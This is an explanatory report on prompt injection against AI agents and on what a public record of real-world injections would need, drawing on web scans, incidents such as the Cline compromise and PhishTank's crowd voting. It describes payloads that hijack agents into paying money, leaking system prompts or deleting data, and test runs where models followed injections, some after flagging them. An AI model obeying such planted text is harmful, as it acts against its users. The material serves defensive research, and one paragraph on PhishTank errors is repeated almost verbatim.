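# What a public record of in-the-wild prompt injection attacks would need to work

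## What prompt injection is and what a public record of it would be for

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model. The attacker writes text that makes the model follow the attacker's instructions instead of its user's or developer's. The attack matters most for agents, AI systems that read outside content and act through tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line, because a hijacked agent can send messages, spend money or run programs. Injections also occur in the wild, meaning in live content or real use rather than in laboratory tests, competitions or demonstrations. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang, 2026) found them on public websites. Security companies, academics and volunteers have each published some of what they have seen, but nobody yet keeps a single public record where anyone can report an injection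 or look one up. Whether such a record could work depends partly on how the attack works and partly on reporting problems that other fields have faced.

### How outside text becomes an instruction

A language model takes in one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and repeatedly predicts a likely next token. Anything meant to influence a particular answer has to be in that sequence. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page. The harness, the software that gives the model tools, permissions and page content, sends the model the developer's instructions followed by the user's request. The model outputs a command to fetch the page. The harness carries out the command and adds the page's text, which a stranger wrote, to the end of the same sequence that holds the developer's instructions. The model then processes the whole sequence again and produces the next step, which may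 be a summary or another command that the harness can carry out.

Harnesses use tags to show where the user's words start and where a tool's output starts, and developers train models to give tool output less authority. These measures help, but they "do not create a hard security boundary" (*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, 2026).

SQL injection, an older weakness, shows what a hard boundary between data and instructions would be. In this attack, a visitor to a website types part of a database query into a form, and the database runs it. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which set the structure of the query first so that the database treats whatever the visitor types as a value, never as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security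 Centre, warns security staff not to expect the same fix for prompt injection, because a language model has no separate categories for data and instructions and only predicts the next token. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains that SQL has a grammar that lets a parser tell code from data, while natural language has no equivalent. If an email asks the reader to forward it to Anna, that request is just content when the user wants a summary, but it may be a task when the user has asked the agent to deal with the inbox.

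In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) give some evidence of what goes wrong inside the model. They wrapped identical passages of ordinary web text in different role tags and trained a simple classifier to tell from the model's internal activity which tag a passage carried. Because the words never changed, the classifier could learn only the tag's effect on that activity. They then applied it to text whose style and tag disagreed. It classified text that sounded like a user but carried the tag for tool output mostly as user text. In trials with agents, injections succeeded more often when the model's internal activity showed more of this confusion. So the model uses the tag as one cue among several to who is speaking, and an attacker controls the others.

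It is not fully settled how permanent the weakness is. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) gives a proof that perfect prevention is impossible in models that represent instructions and data in the same space without an enforced separation. The proof does not rule out making successful attacks rare, or building new architectures that enforce the separation. However, *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists that separation as an open research problem, with the qualifier "if attainable". OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, has expressed a similar view, writing that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" (quoted in Fortune, 2025).

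Models have nonetheless become harder to fool. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that most of the attacks the company knows of that try to extract secrets from ChatGPT conversations fail because the model refuses. Attacks have changed in response, and the most effective real ones now resemble social engineering, such as a plausible message about office business. OpenAI compares spotting them to spotting a lie, often without the necessary context. It therefore tries to limit what a manipulated agent can do, for instance by asking the user before information leaves the conversation. A record of attacks would not fix the underlying weakness either, but it would help the people who build and guard agents, who need to know what attackers actually try while that weakness lasts.

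### Direct and indirect injection

Cameron Mattis, an executive at the payments company Stripe, added a line to his LinkedIn profile asking any language model that read it to include a recipe for flan in its message. NDTV reports that Mattis later shared screenshots of a recruiter's message that approached him about a job and included a full flan recipe. When someone asked whether the post was satire, Mattis replied that the recruiter had admitted it was not, according to the Daily Dot. Most likely, a recruiting tool collected the profile and gave it to a language model with an instruction to write a personal message, and the model followed Mattis's line as well as the tool's instruction.

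This is indirect injection, because Mattis never touched the recruiter's software and the text arrived in content that the model processed. The injection would have been direct if Mattis had opened a recruiter's chatbot, meant only for questions about vacancies, and talked it into giving the recipe. The US standards agency, NIST (2025), likewise defines a direct attack as one by a user of the system and an indirect attack as one by a third party. The person harmed by an indirect attack is often the user.

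A shared record would probably hold mostly indirect injections, because they sit in pages, emails and documents where someone other than the attacker can find and report them. A direct injection is usually recorded only in a private chat log.

### Vulnerability, attempt, incident, demonstration

Reports about prompt injection run together four things that a record has to keep apart.

A vulnerability is a weakness in a product. Researchers at Aim Labs found one in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant with access to a company's mail and files. The flaw could have let an outsider extract data without the user clicking anything. The public vulnerability record, as republished by GCVE (2025), lists its exploitation status as "none". Windows Central's *Microsoft Copilot's own default configuration exposed users* reports Microsoft's statement that no attacker had reached customers' data before the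 company patched the flaw.

An attempt is an injection that someone has planted, whether or not any agent obeys it. The security company Zscaler described two such campaigns, one of which used hidden instructions on a website to try to make a visiting agent pay a small sum in cryptocurrency.

An incident is an attempt that caused harm. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* concerns Cline, a coding agent. Its makers used a language model to sort users' problem reports, and an unknown actor reportedly used an injection as one step towards getting Cline's publishing credentials. In February 2026, someone released an unauthorised version of Cline, which also installed software that users had not asked for.

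A demonstration is a researcher's proof that an attack is possible. Without attacking any member of the public, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) showed in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* that an ordinary-looking software project could lead a coding agent to hand over control of a developer's computer.

The same text can belong under any of these headings, as Zscaler's payment page shows. On the live site, the hidden text was an attempt. Zscaler's researchers then tested the page on their own agent in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, using different language models. Mascellino (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents*, reports that a few of the models made the payment and most did not. Each payment in the sandbox was a demonstration, since nobody lost anything. If a commercial shopping agent would pay because of that text without asking its owner,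 the text is evidence of a vulnerability in the product, which the product's maker would need to fix. If a customer's agent did pay, there was an incident. The correct heading depends on who placed the text, which agent processed it, what that agent could do and what happened next. An entry that preserves only the text therefore does not contain enough information to justify its label (the judgement attached to an entry, for example that it is malicious or that it worked).

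It is not clear that anyone lost money to that page. SC Media reports that the attacker's wallet had received some payments, but none for the amount the page requested. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that collects news about AI harms and classifies it automatically. Its entry *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026) classes the campaigns as an "AI incident" with realised harm and mentions financial losses. Another entry, *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026), gives Hall and Engelbrecht's demonstration the same label, citing "direct harm" through "potential unauthorized access". The monitor marks these texts as AI-generated and not the organisation's official view. They also fit poorly with the definitions in OECD's *Name it to tame it*, where an incident requires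 actual harm and an event that could plausibly lead to harm is a hazard. Under those definitions, the demonstration is at most a hazard.

Conventional computer security has stricter rules for this. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a catalogue of software flaws that attackers have used. CISA's *Reducing the Significant Risk of Known Exploited Vulnerabilities* accepts both attempted and successful exploitation as grounds for listing a flaw, but not scanning, security research or proof-of-concept code. The rule needs some adjustment for injections. CISA defines an attempted exploitation as an attacker running code against a particular target. Hidden text on a web page can reach any agent that visits, and months may pass before one does, so an injection attempt has to be counted from when the attacker plants the text.

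However, a public record can't simply leave out demonstrations. According to *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, the unknown actor in the Cline case had found a public proof of concept by the security researcher Adnan Khan, who was still trying to get a response from Cline. A record that excluded Khan's work as "only research" would have been missing the origin of a real attack.

### Who would use the record

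Companies that filter web pages or email before an agent processes them need to know where injections are now. An entry is useful to them if it arrives quickly and gives the address, the payload (the exact text or file that carries the attack) and the payload's place in the page. They also need to know what the author wanted. *Fooling AI Agents*, an article by Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, lists telling benign prompts from malicious ones among defenders' basic requirements. The article itself has a protective notice near the top that tells AI agents not to follow the commands and certain links further down. A filter that blocked every instruction to AI agents would therefore block the article.

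A serious objection to using a record as a blocklist is that an attacker can reword an injection in endless ways, which is why David C advises against filtering out known bad phrases. This limits how useful the wording alone is to a defender, but it doesn't affect the rest of an entry. Details that are harder for the attacker to replace, such as a well-regarded domain or the account that receives the money, should stay useful for longer.

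Developers want more context and can often wait a little longer for it. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* describes training the company's models to ignore injections, updating automated monitors as new attacks emerge and paying researchers who report new routes of attack. To write a patch, a developer has to know which product and version failed and which tools and permissions it had, and would like to know before the public does. For training, variety matters more than volume. Ye and colleagues think current defences rely mostly on models memorising familiar attacks, whereas a model that correctly identifies where text came from should be protected against new attacks too. Training on a thousand copies of one template, the same wording with only a name or a number changed, would encourage memorisation.

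Evaluators, who measure how well models resist prompt injection, need to be able to rerun an attack. Zscaler's test agent had a web browser, a payment tool and a general instruction to help developers with coding problems, and changing any of these might change the result. An evaluator therefore needs the page as the agent received it, the task and a description of the harness. NIST notes that an evaluation measures vulnerability at one moment and that new attacks can change the assessment, so evaluators also need a supply of new attacks. They need some of these as a held-out set, which is kept private so that developers cannot train on it.

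Researchers and officials who count injections need the payload least. The OECD hopes that tracking real incidents will give policymakers evidence, but that only works if someone has checked the harm and decided what counts as one incident. The same template on a thousand pages could be counted as one campaign or a thousand separate acts. Anyone using the record to identify a trend also needs to know which attacks it misses.

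These needs conflict. A filtering company wants the payload immediately, the maker of an unpatched product wants it withheld, and an evaluator wants part of the collection never to be published.

### Four problems, and where others have met them

Every system that collects reports of abuse faces four problems. Someone has to decide on labels, and honest reporters will disagree about them. Attackers can poison the record, or a detector trained on it, with false reports or votes. Coverage is uneven because contributors send only some of what they happen to see. It is also hard to decide when to publish, because early publication warns defenders but can also make an attack more likely, as CISA observes of proof-of-concept code.

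Scans of the public web are the closest thing to an existing record of injections, and they show directly how hard injections are to label and to cover. PhishTank, a public list of phishing sites, and the spam buttons in webmail services let users vote on labels, so attackers can vote too. VirusTotal runs each file through many malware detectors, so it shows how to interpret conflicting labels. DShield, which pools firewall logs from volunteers, and shared blocklists illustrate the problem of coverage, since each contributor sees only some of the attacks. CVE, the public numbering system for software flaws, and CISA's catalogue depend on decisions about when to publish. Records of malicious software packages and agent skills (add-ons that give an agent new instructions or abilities) are similar to records of injections because their evidence is also dangerous to store and share. AI incident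 databases and confidential reporting schemes have to establish harm, often from people or companies with reasons to stay quiet. Organisers of prompt injection competitions know which of the attacks they collected worked, but those attacks were made under rules that real attackers don't have to follow.

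## Scans of the public web for injections

Khodayari and colleagues published the most detailed search of the public web for injections, with a count for each step. Three companies have also published searches, but they give examples or percentages instead of totals.

### From 1.2 billion addresses to 15,387 injections

Khodayari and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (named sites such as blog.example.com) for 3,963 phrases typical of injections. Most of the material came from the October 2025 edition of Common Crawl, a public archive that saves a large sample of the web every month. The team also queried Censys and Shodan, two search engines that index internet servers and their responses. These searches produced 31,206 candidate injections.

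Two researchers divided the candidates between them and judged each one against six validation rules. They cross-checked 200 random entries from each share and discussed their disagreements. They confirmed 15,387 injections, about half of the candidates, on 11,722 pages. The proportion confirmed varied a lot by source.

| Source | Candidates | Confirmed | Share confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 27,860 | 12,075 | 43% |
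| Censys | 2,805 | 2,771 | 99% |
| Shodan | 541 | 541 | 100% |

Censys probably looks like a much cleaner source than Common Crawl because of where the text was found. Many of the injections are in HTTP headers, lines of technical information that a server sends with a page and browsers don't display. The validation rules accept a match in a header without further judgement, which is reasonable because an instruction in a header called X-AI has hardly any possible reader other than an AI. Censys and Shodan index headers, so searches there would turn up many of these easy cases.

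Headers account for 7,887 of the 15,387 injections, so more than half of the positive labels came from a rule. If that rule accepted every header match, the reviewers judged about 23,300 other candidates and confirmed 7,500, roughly a third. Reviewers for a shared record should expect something similar, with the label almost automatic in a few locations and most matches in ordinary web text not being injections.

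The paper doesn't report how often the two researchers agreed in the cross-check. Anyone planning a shared record would want to know how much two trained people disagree about the same page.

The data are partly public. The open package is meant to contain the injection strings, the labels and the scripts. The team left out web addresses and anything else that identifies a site, to avoid drawing unwanted attention to the sites' owners. Researchers who want the full data have to apply and explain their purpose. An outsider can therefore relabel the strings but needs approval to see the page around each one, and the correct label often depends on that page.

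### Articles about injections

The phrases attackers use also appear in writing about attacks. In a sweep of Common Crawl published in April 2026, Google found that a naive search returned mostly harmless text from research papers, teaching material and security articles. It therefore worked in three stages. It first searched for well-known wordings, then used its Gemini model to assess the purpose of each suspicious text and whether it fit the subject of the page or looked out of place. Finally, people reviewed the results.

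Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes the same difficulty at the security company Forcepoint, which looked for phrases such as "If you are an LLM". Sewani suggests checking whether the page hides the text, and whether the text is a command to an AI or a quoted example. These checks help but don't settle every case, because some injections are visible on the page, and Unit 42's article both quotes attacks and gives AI readers instructions of its own. Sewani adds that these checks are hard to do at scale.

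The problem is worse because injections are rare. The academic study found about 9,700 of its affected pages in Common Crawl, or roughly eight for every million addresses searched. A detector that caught every injection and wrongly flagged only one harmless page in 10,000 would still raise about a hundred false alarms for eight real cases in a million pages.

A language model can do some of the sorting, as Gemini did for Google, but it has to read the injections and may follow them. Khodayari and colleagues cite this risk as one reason to be cautious about such detectors, and they expect that a lot of manual checking would still be needed. People would submit articles about attacks to a shared record by mistake, and the record's own pages would set off other people's scanners.

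### Protest, pranks and theft

Site owners seem to have written most of the injections in the academic study themselves, for their own purposes, although the word "attack" suggests an outsider tampering with someone else's page. Of the injections, 78% were in a site's own content, 20% were in content hosted by a third-party platform, and only 1.4% came from user interactions.

The researchers grouped the injections by meaning and labelled each group with one or more purposes. Disruption is the largest category, with 8,894 injections, nearly all of which are instructions to produce garbage such as random strings or endless repetition. 4,093 injections are meant to protect data, typically by forbidding AI systems to reuse personal information or copyrighted work. 3,096 are meant to expose bots, for instance by telling any AI that fills in a form to include a certain word. 1,521 are meant to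 improve someone's reputation through favourable reviews, citations or promotion. For 2,632, the researchers could tell that the author wanted to override the model's task, but not why.

The study counts disruption as offensive and data protection as defensive, but the two often appear on the same host. Disruption appears on 1,864 of the 2,042 hosts and data protection on 1,795, so at least 1,617 hosts must have both. In one published example, the writer asks the model for random numbers and then declares that anyone who trains an AI on the site gives up their own intellectual property. The writer was probably annoyed with scrapers (programs that copy web content in bulk) and wanted to spoil their data. Whether that counts as an attack or self-defence depends mostly on one's view of the scraping.

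Only 13 injections, on 10 hosts, are attempts to steal data. Nine are requests for the system prompt (the instructions a developer gives the model in advance), and four are requests for secrets such as access keys. Even some of these may be jokes, such as one instructing the model to email its prompt data together with a limerick about cheese.

Sewani's ten cases show how much a classification can depend on the reviewer's assumptions. Sewani classifies one case as theft of an access key, but the same text tells the AI not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the prize in a hacking puzzle, so it may well be part of a game. Another case imitates an internal control string of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to make an AI refuse to answer. Its code contains the note "AI funnies", which Sewani reads as cover in case someone inspects the page, although it could be an honest description.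 A third case hides a notice that the copyright owner forbids AI systems to respond, and asks for a poem about corn instead. Sewani calls this denial of service by impersonating an authority. If the site's owner wrote the notice, there was no impersonation, and Khodayari and colleagues would probably have filed it under data protection.

A reviewer can usually see what instructions a text contains but has to guess the motive behind them from context. It would therefore be better to record the motive separately and with lower confidence.

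### Copies, pages and hosts

Many of the 15,387 injections are copies of each other. To group them, Khodayari and colleagues lowercased each text, removed the punctuation and replaced numbers and random strings with placeholders. They then put texts into one template if their sets of meaningful words were more than 75% similar. This left 363 templates. The most common one accounts for 3,504 injections on 2,722 pages, and 54 templates cover 95% of all cases. Another 144 templates occur only once.

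How common each kind of injection appears depends heavily on whether one counts injections or hosts. Injections in a header called X-LLM number 1,022, less than 7% of the total, but they appear on 1,017 hosts, half of all the hosts in the study. Instructions to cite a page as a source are about half as numerous, at 542, but come from only two hosts. Texts that protect personal information are about as numerous as texts that assert copyright, but they appear on four times as many hosts. Khodayari and colleagues think that larger content providers may have put up many of the copyright notices.

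The reuse of templates has several possible explanations. Sewani takes it as a sign of organised tooling. Khodayari and colleagues, with far more data, write that their results show a practice becoming routine but no coordination. People also copy jokes and notices from one another, which would produce the same pattern. To support any of these readings, a record would need to list each sighting under its template, with its date and host.

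The academic team also argues that defences aimed at the 54 common templates would have an outsized effect. That is true of the number of injections blocked, but most of those would be protests or pranks, and the rare wordings might matter more.

### How long injections last

In January 2026 the researchers revisited the pages where the injection was in an HTML element, the part of a page's code that a browser normally displays. Of these 4,608 injections, 236 were visible to a human reader and 2,703 were present but hidden, for example as white text on a white background. Another 1,583, about a third, were gone.

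Some of these had been in job or product listings that had expired, or in forms that the owner had changed. A site may also have detected the automated browser and sent it a different page, so the team reloaded pages in an ordinary browser and looked at them by hand.

The same study also retrieved earlier copies of the Common Crawl pages that had an injection in October 2025, using the Internet Archive. Of the pages with a copy from three months before, 93% already had an injection. The figure was 77% at six months and 66% at a year.

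Injections appear long-lived when traced backwards and short-lived when traced forwards, partly because the backward check started from pages that still had an injection in October 2025. A page that carried one for only two weeks that spring could not be in the sample, so long-lived cases are over-represented and the typical lifetime is probably shorter than these figures suggest. The forward check leaves out headers, which may change less often. The missing texts also came from only 95 hosts, so a few large sites that cleared out old listings could explain much of the loss.

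Even with these doubts, a link is not enough evidence. A record that stored only addresses could have lost about a third of this group within a few months, and a reviewer who opened a report late would sometimes find nothing at the address. The reporter has to save the page at the time, including its headers.

### Whether the injections work

Khodayari and colleagues next tested whether models obey the injections they had found. They removed duplicate texts, picked 100 at random and took one page for each. They asked 13 models to summarise each page, which they supplied in four formats: plain text, HTML code, the server's raw response with its headers, and a structured snapshot of the page as a browser displays it. They read the outputs of all 5,200 runs.

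The models followed the injection in 81 runs, or 1.6%. They did so most often when the page was in plain text, at 3.9% across all models and 8% for the smallest ones. Reducing a page to plain text removes the code that would show the model a sentence was hidden. For raw responses the rate was only 0.2%, but that is partly because about a quarter of those runs ended in an error, largely because the input was too long for the model. In six runs the model pointed out the injection and then followed it anyway.

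These percentages don't measure the chance that an agent gets into trouble on a random affected page, because the sample contains each distinct text once. A line that occurs on thousands of pages counts no more than one that occurs on a single page. The models also had no tools and only wrote summaries, so a command to delete files could have no effect. The two closed models, which include OpenAI's GPT-5.4, obeyed in 5 of 800 runs, but OpenAI has released stronger models since. The authors describe the test as a measure of susceptibility in one controlled task, which could be higher or lower elsewhere.

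A smaller, newer experiment suggests how much the task matters. *Prompt injection in HTTP headers* (Andrews, 2026) reports tests with three Claude models inside Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. By default, the models ignored test instructions they found in a site's headers. When the user had asked them to do as the site directed, they complied in seven of nine further runs.

### How three companies rate what they find

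Google sorts its findings into pranks, helpful guidance, search engine optimisation, attempts to deter AI agents, data theft and destruction. It treats the last two as malicious. Helpful guidance includes, for instance, a site's instructions for AI tools to add relevant context for its readers when summarising it. One deterrent page sends AI agents to a second page where the text never stops loading.

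Google repeated its scan on several editions of the archive and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. This increase is hard to interpret without absolute numbers, because it could mean a rise from 25 cases to 33 or from 2,500 to 3,300. The academic data contain 13 theft attempts, so a few new websites would be enough to produce a similar rise there.

Google also saw little use of advanced attacks, such as the data theft prompts that security researchers had published in 2025, and concluded that attackers have not yet used this research at scale. This is some evidence against the fear that publishing such research helps attackers. But the search started from popular phrases, which an attacker who had studied the research would have good reason to avoid.

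Unit 42 relies on telemetry, the data that its parent company's security products collect, and rates each injection by intent. Playful or protective text is low severity. Attempts to bias a hiring decision or a review are medium, and attempts to obtain money or get a scam approved are high. Attempts to destroy data, leak sensitive information or crash the system are critical. Unit 42 chose intent because it has little information about which injections succeed.

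As a result, the scale measures how much harm an attack would do if an agent obeyed it, not how likely the agent is to obey. A single line in a page's code that tells an AI to delete its database is rated critical. The most elaborate case in the article, a scam advertisement for military-style glasses, is rated one level lower. Its page contains 24 separate attempts to persuade an AI reviewer to approve it, using encoded text, invisible characters and several languages. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which such an attack has fooled a deployed ad checker. Google found commands to delete a user's files, but judged them unlikely to succeed and thought most of the people who wrote them were experimenting or joking.

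Two scans can classify even the same request differently. Khodayari and colleagues cite a line asking for the word "cabbage" five million times as an example of offensive disruption. Unit 42 found the same request on a blog about web accessibility and rated it low.

The two studies also differ on what injections usually look like. In Unit 42's telemetry, the most common delivery method is plain visible text, at 38%, whereas Khodayari and colleagues classify 87% of their cases as invisible. Part of the difference comes from headers, which make up half of Khodayari and colleagues' collection but do not appear among Unit 42's methods. The samples also differ, since Unit 42 used customers' traffic and Khodayari and colleagues used a web archive. The comparison cannot go much further because Unit 42 publishes percentages without totals. Its article gives two figures for text hidden in HTML attributes,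 19.8% and 18.6%, and without counts readers cannot tell which is right.

One site appears in both Unit 42's list and Sewani's. It contains a hidden comment with instructions for an agent to send $5,000 through PayPal. The two companies agree that this is attempted financial fraud, but adding their lists together would count it twice.

### Scans from the second half of 2026

More recent scans have looked at parts of websites that mainly machines read, and found very few injections. Andrews examined the headers of 217 million page responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 edition, and found headers meant for AI systems on 7,959 sites. Most of these headers direct an agent to another resource, often an llms.txt file, which describes the site to language models. Only 30 sites sent what Andrews classes as injection attempts, and 22 of those were pranks.

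The earlier academic study found header injections on about 1,640 hosts. The smaller sample can't explain this gap, since crawling ten times as many sites would still find only about 300. Some of the earlier cases came from Censys and Shodan, and some sites may have dropped their headers in the eleven months between the two crawls. The definitions probably differ too. The earlier study accepted header matches by rule, while Andrews sorted headers by content and treats some protests against AI separately from injections. Nobody can tell from the published figures how much each of these contributes. A record that listed both collections as "header injection" would seem to show a steep drop that may not have happened.

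Andrews's company, Signals Corps, also read the llms.txt files of 113,457 sites and found two injection attempts. Common Crawl's *What is actually inside llms.txt* counts 587,302 usable llms.txt files from one 2026 crawl, and Search Engine Journal reports that ten of them matched Common Crawl's strictest test for injected instructions. Both rates are a little under one in 55,000. With counts this small, the close agreement is partly luck, but injections in these files seem to be very rare.

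### What all of these scans miss

The scans probably cover protest and pranks quite well but serious theft poorly, because someone who wants to rob an agent has a reason to hide from Common Crawl, while a blogger who wants to annoy scrapers doesn't. The low number of theft attempts in the scans is weak evidence of what happens in places that a web archive can't reach.

The most important of these places may be private email and shared documents, which none of the scans covers. An agent with inbox access is a more rewarding target than a crawler.

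A website can also recognise an AI agent and show the injection only to it. Khodayari and colleagues acknowledge that their data would not contain such pages. In Andrews's scan, 139 sites sent a header that recorded whether the visitor was an AI bot, and in 136 cases the header classified Common Crawl's crawler as one. These sites may do nothing with that information, but any of them could use it to choose which page to send.

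Text searches miss instructions inside images, which matters for agents that work from screenshots. They also have trouble with text that a page assembles only after it has loaded. The scam advertisement in Unit 42's article does this after a delay, and it draws some of its text as a picture. It also repeats its instructions in French, Chinese, Russian and Hebrew. A search for English phrases would find it only because it includes plain English versions too, and would miss a page written entirely in another language. Khodayari and colleagues describe their total as a lower bound for these reasons.

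Social media is another large gap, because Common Crawl skips pages that require a login or forbid crawling. Cameron Mattis's LinkedIn profile, with its request for a flan recipe, would probably not be in the archive. Google announced a separate study of social media in April, but it does not appear to have published one by early December 2026. DavidTKeane's small public dataset, *moltbook-agent-social-ai-prompt-injection-dataset*, lists about 3,080 findings from Moltbook, a social network whose members are AI agents. It can't stand in for data from LinkedIn or Facebook, where people write most of the posts and an agent reads them on somebody's behalf.

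## PhishTank and webmail spam reports, where users vote

The scans of the web relied on a few trained reviewers. A record that anyone can report to would soon receive more reports than such a small group could read, but the reporters could check each other's reports. PhishTank, a public list of phishing sites (websites that imitate a bank or another company to collect passwords), has worked this way since 2006, and the spam buttons in webmail work similarly. Both systems have had to handle honest mistakes for years, and webmail has also had to handle votes from attackers.

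### From a report to a verdict

Anyone who registers with a valid email address can submit a suspicious web address, according to PhishTank's *FAQ*. Other members then look at the submission, visit the site if they want to, and vote "phish", "not a phish" or "don't know". PhishTank publishes the verdict once enough members have voted. The number required depends on the voters' past records and is always more than one. Security companies can download the list for free and block the addresses on it.

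PhishTank shows members the running tally only after they have voted, so that early opinions don't sway later ones. It also gives more weight to votes from members with a good reputation, as eWeek's *dive into the phishtank* describes. The developers told Moore and Clayton that they weight votes by each member's accuracy over time (*Evaluating the Wisdom of Crowds in Assessing Phishing Websites*, 2008).

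Moore and Clayton, computer scientists at the University of Cambridge, examined 200,908 addresses that people submitted to PhishTank between February and September 2007. In 24,254 cases the site went offline before voting ended, which left 176,654 submissions with a verdict. PhishTank's public records listed who voted on each submission and how the vote split, but not which way each person voted.

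### A crowd that is mostly 25 people

The study covers 3,798 users and 881,511 votes, an average of 232 per user. Most people voted only a few times, while the most active voted more than 100,000 times. PhishTank's 25 moderators, many of them recruited from the leading voters, cast 74% of all votes. Two anti-phishing organisations made 62% of submissions by passing on their own unchecked lists.

Moore and Clayton found that the number of votes per user follows a power law. Among users with more than 30 votes, the share with more than x votes is roughly (x/30)^−0.65. By this formula, about 22% of these users should have more than 300 votes, 5% more than 3,000 and 1% more than 30,000.

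This weakens the usual argument for crowds, that many honest voters will outweigh an occasional mistake or dishonest participant. When a few people cast most of the votes, one of them can do a lot of damage by turning dishonest or losing interest. Voting was still concentrated in January 2017, when three members cast 76% of the month's votes.

### What honest voters get wrong

Inexperienced users made many more mistakes. Voters rejected 44% of the addresses from people who submitted only one. The figure was 30% for people with two to ten submissions, 17% for those with 11 to 100, and 1.2% for the most active. Most of the rejected reports seem to have been honest errors. Some people sent in every link from their spam, and others reported fraud other than phishing. The moderators also disagreed about what counts as phishing. Some counted websites that recruit people to launder stolen money,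 because the money often comes from phishing.

The published verdicts were much more accurate than the raw reports. Moore and Clayton found 39 false positives, of which 30 were legitimate banks and nine were scams of another kind. The main addresses of eBay and two American banks were among the 39. They also found three phishing sites that voters had cleared. Twelve of these 42 wrong verdicts were unanimous.

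Voters wrongly marked 39 legitimate addresses as phishing, including the main addresses of eBay and two American banks. They also cleared three phishing sites. Twelve of these 42 wrong verdicts were unanimous.

Voters correctly labelled more than 170,000 submissions as "phish". They also gave that label to at least 39 of the roughly 5,300 submissions that were not phishing, or 0.7%. The true figure is probably higher, because an error was discovered only if someone disputed it. PhishTank also replaced old verdicts without keeping a public history, so the researchers had to recheck its records periodically to notice any reversals. A record of injections should keep its old labels visible, if only so that outsiders can measure how often it is wrong.

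Voters make unanimous mistakes because the same things fool them. Virus Bulletin (2006) describes SpamOrHam, a project in which members of the public sorted emails. Many voters thought a fraudulent PayPal message was legitimate, and several marked a real marketing email from US Airways as spam.

Moore and Clayton looked for the same pattern among 161 PhishTank users who voted mostly on disputed submissions. These users had voted on the same submissions nearly ninety times as often as random choice would predict. *How wise are crowds when assessing phishing websites?* (Moore, 2008), a shorter account of the research, puts the factor at about a thousand, so its size is uncertain. Some of the overlap comes from how the study picked these users. Only 3% of submissions drew conflicting votes, so people who vote mostly on that 3% will often vote on the same ones by chance, which alone could account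 for a factor of roughly 9 to 33. The researchers think shared honest mistakes are a likelier explanation for the rest than collusion.

### How long a verdict takes

In the 2007 data, PhishTank took a median of about 15 hours to verify a submission and a mean of 46 hours. Moore and Clayton compared PhishTank with a private company whose employees check suspected sites. For sites that both found, PhishTank typically received the address about 11 minutes before the company but confirmed it 16 hours after. The company took eight seconds on average to verify a site, probably because one employee submitted and verified it in a single step.

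The delay later varied enormously, as PhishTank's monthly statistics for April 2013, April 2015, February 2016, January 2017 and May 2017 show.

| Month | Submissions | Verdicts | Share of verdicts that were "phish" | Median time to verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2013 | 35,237 | 19,487 | 93% | 4 hours |
| April 2015 | 80,956 | 35,638 | 98% | 15 hours |
| February 2016 | 65,195 | 13,745 | 94% | 9 days |
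| January 2017 | 64,612 | 6,002 | 93% | 35 days |
| May 2017 | 58,556 | 6,178 | 99% | 13 hours |

The 35 days may partly reflect volunteers working through a backlog, so new reports that January may not have waited that long. But there were also far fewer verdicts than submissions. PhishTank does not allow votes on sites that have gone offline, so when voting is slow, reports often never get a verdict.

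Most phishing sites do their damage quickly. In *Sunrise to Sunset*, Oest, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tracked visits to phishing pages that imitated one large financial company, using the traces those pages left on the company's servers. On average, the last victim visited 21 hours after the first. The sites appeared in a phishing feed almost nine hours after the first visit, by which time 63% of the victims had already come. If someone had reported such a site to PhishTank at that point and the vote had taken 15 hours, the verdict would have arrived about three hours after the last victim. This comparison is rough because it combines averages and medians from different years.

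Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *7 Days Later*, object that the earlier data cover only one brand, and only pages that load material from its servers. They checked 286,237 phishing addresses targeting many brands every half hour, starting when each address entered an industry feed. Half of the sites were gone within five and a half hours, though the mean lifespan was 54 hours because some lasted for weeks. A vote that took 15 hours would therefore finish after more than half of the sites had gone. Professional systems can also be slow. Google Safe Browsing, the blocklist built into Chrome and other browsers, listed only 18% of these addresses and took four and a half days on average to do so.

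A late verdict still has some value, since the largest tenth of the attacks that Oest and colleagues studied accounted for 89% of the victims, and some of those campaigns stayed online for months. Injections on public web pages also tend to last for months, so a day-long vote would be tolerable there. Such a vote would be much less useful for an injection in an email, which an agent may read within minutes.

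### Three attacks, and why simple defences fail

Moore and Clayton expected attackers to submit legitimate sites to PhishTank, vote that legitimate sites are phishing, or vote that phishing sites are legitimate. Someone who only wants to protect their own phishing site needs just the last of these, and can vote honestly on all other sites. Someone who wants to discredit PhishTank would combine the first two, for instance by submitting a well-known bank's site and then voting that it is phishing.

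The simplest defence is to limit how much each user can do. But the most useful volunteers vote tens of thousands of times, so a limit low enough to stop an attacker would stop them too. An attacker can also get around the limit with a Sybil attack, posing as many independent users. This is easy for the many phishers who already control networks of hijacked computers.

PhishTank could instead require a number of correct votes before a user's opinion counts, and its developers said it did. This fails because correct votes are easy to get. Of the 176,654 submissions with a verdict, voters rejected only 5,295. A program that always voted "phish", without opening any pages, would have agreed with the verdict in 171,359 cases, or 97%. It would reach 100 correct votes after about 103 attempts. In the five months in the table above, it would have agreed with between 93% and 99% of verdicts.

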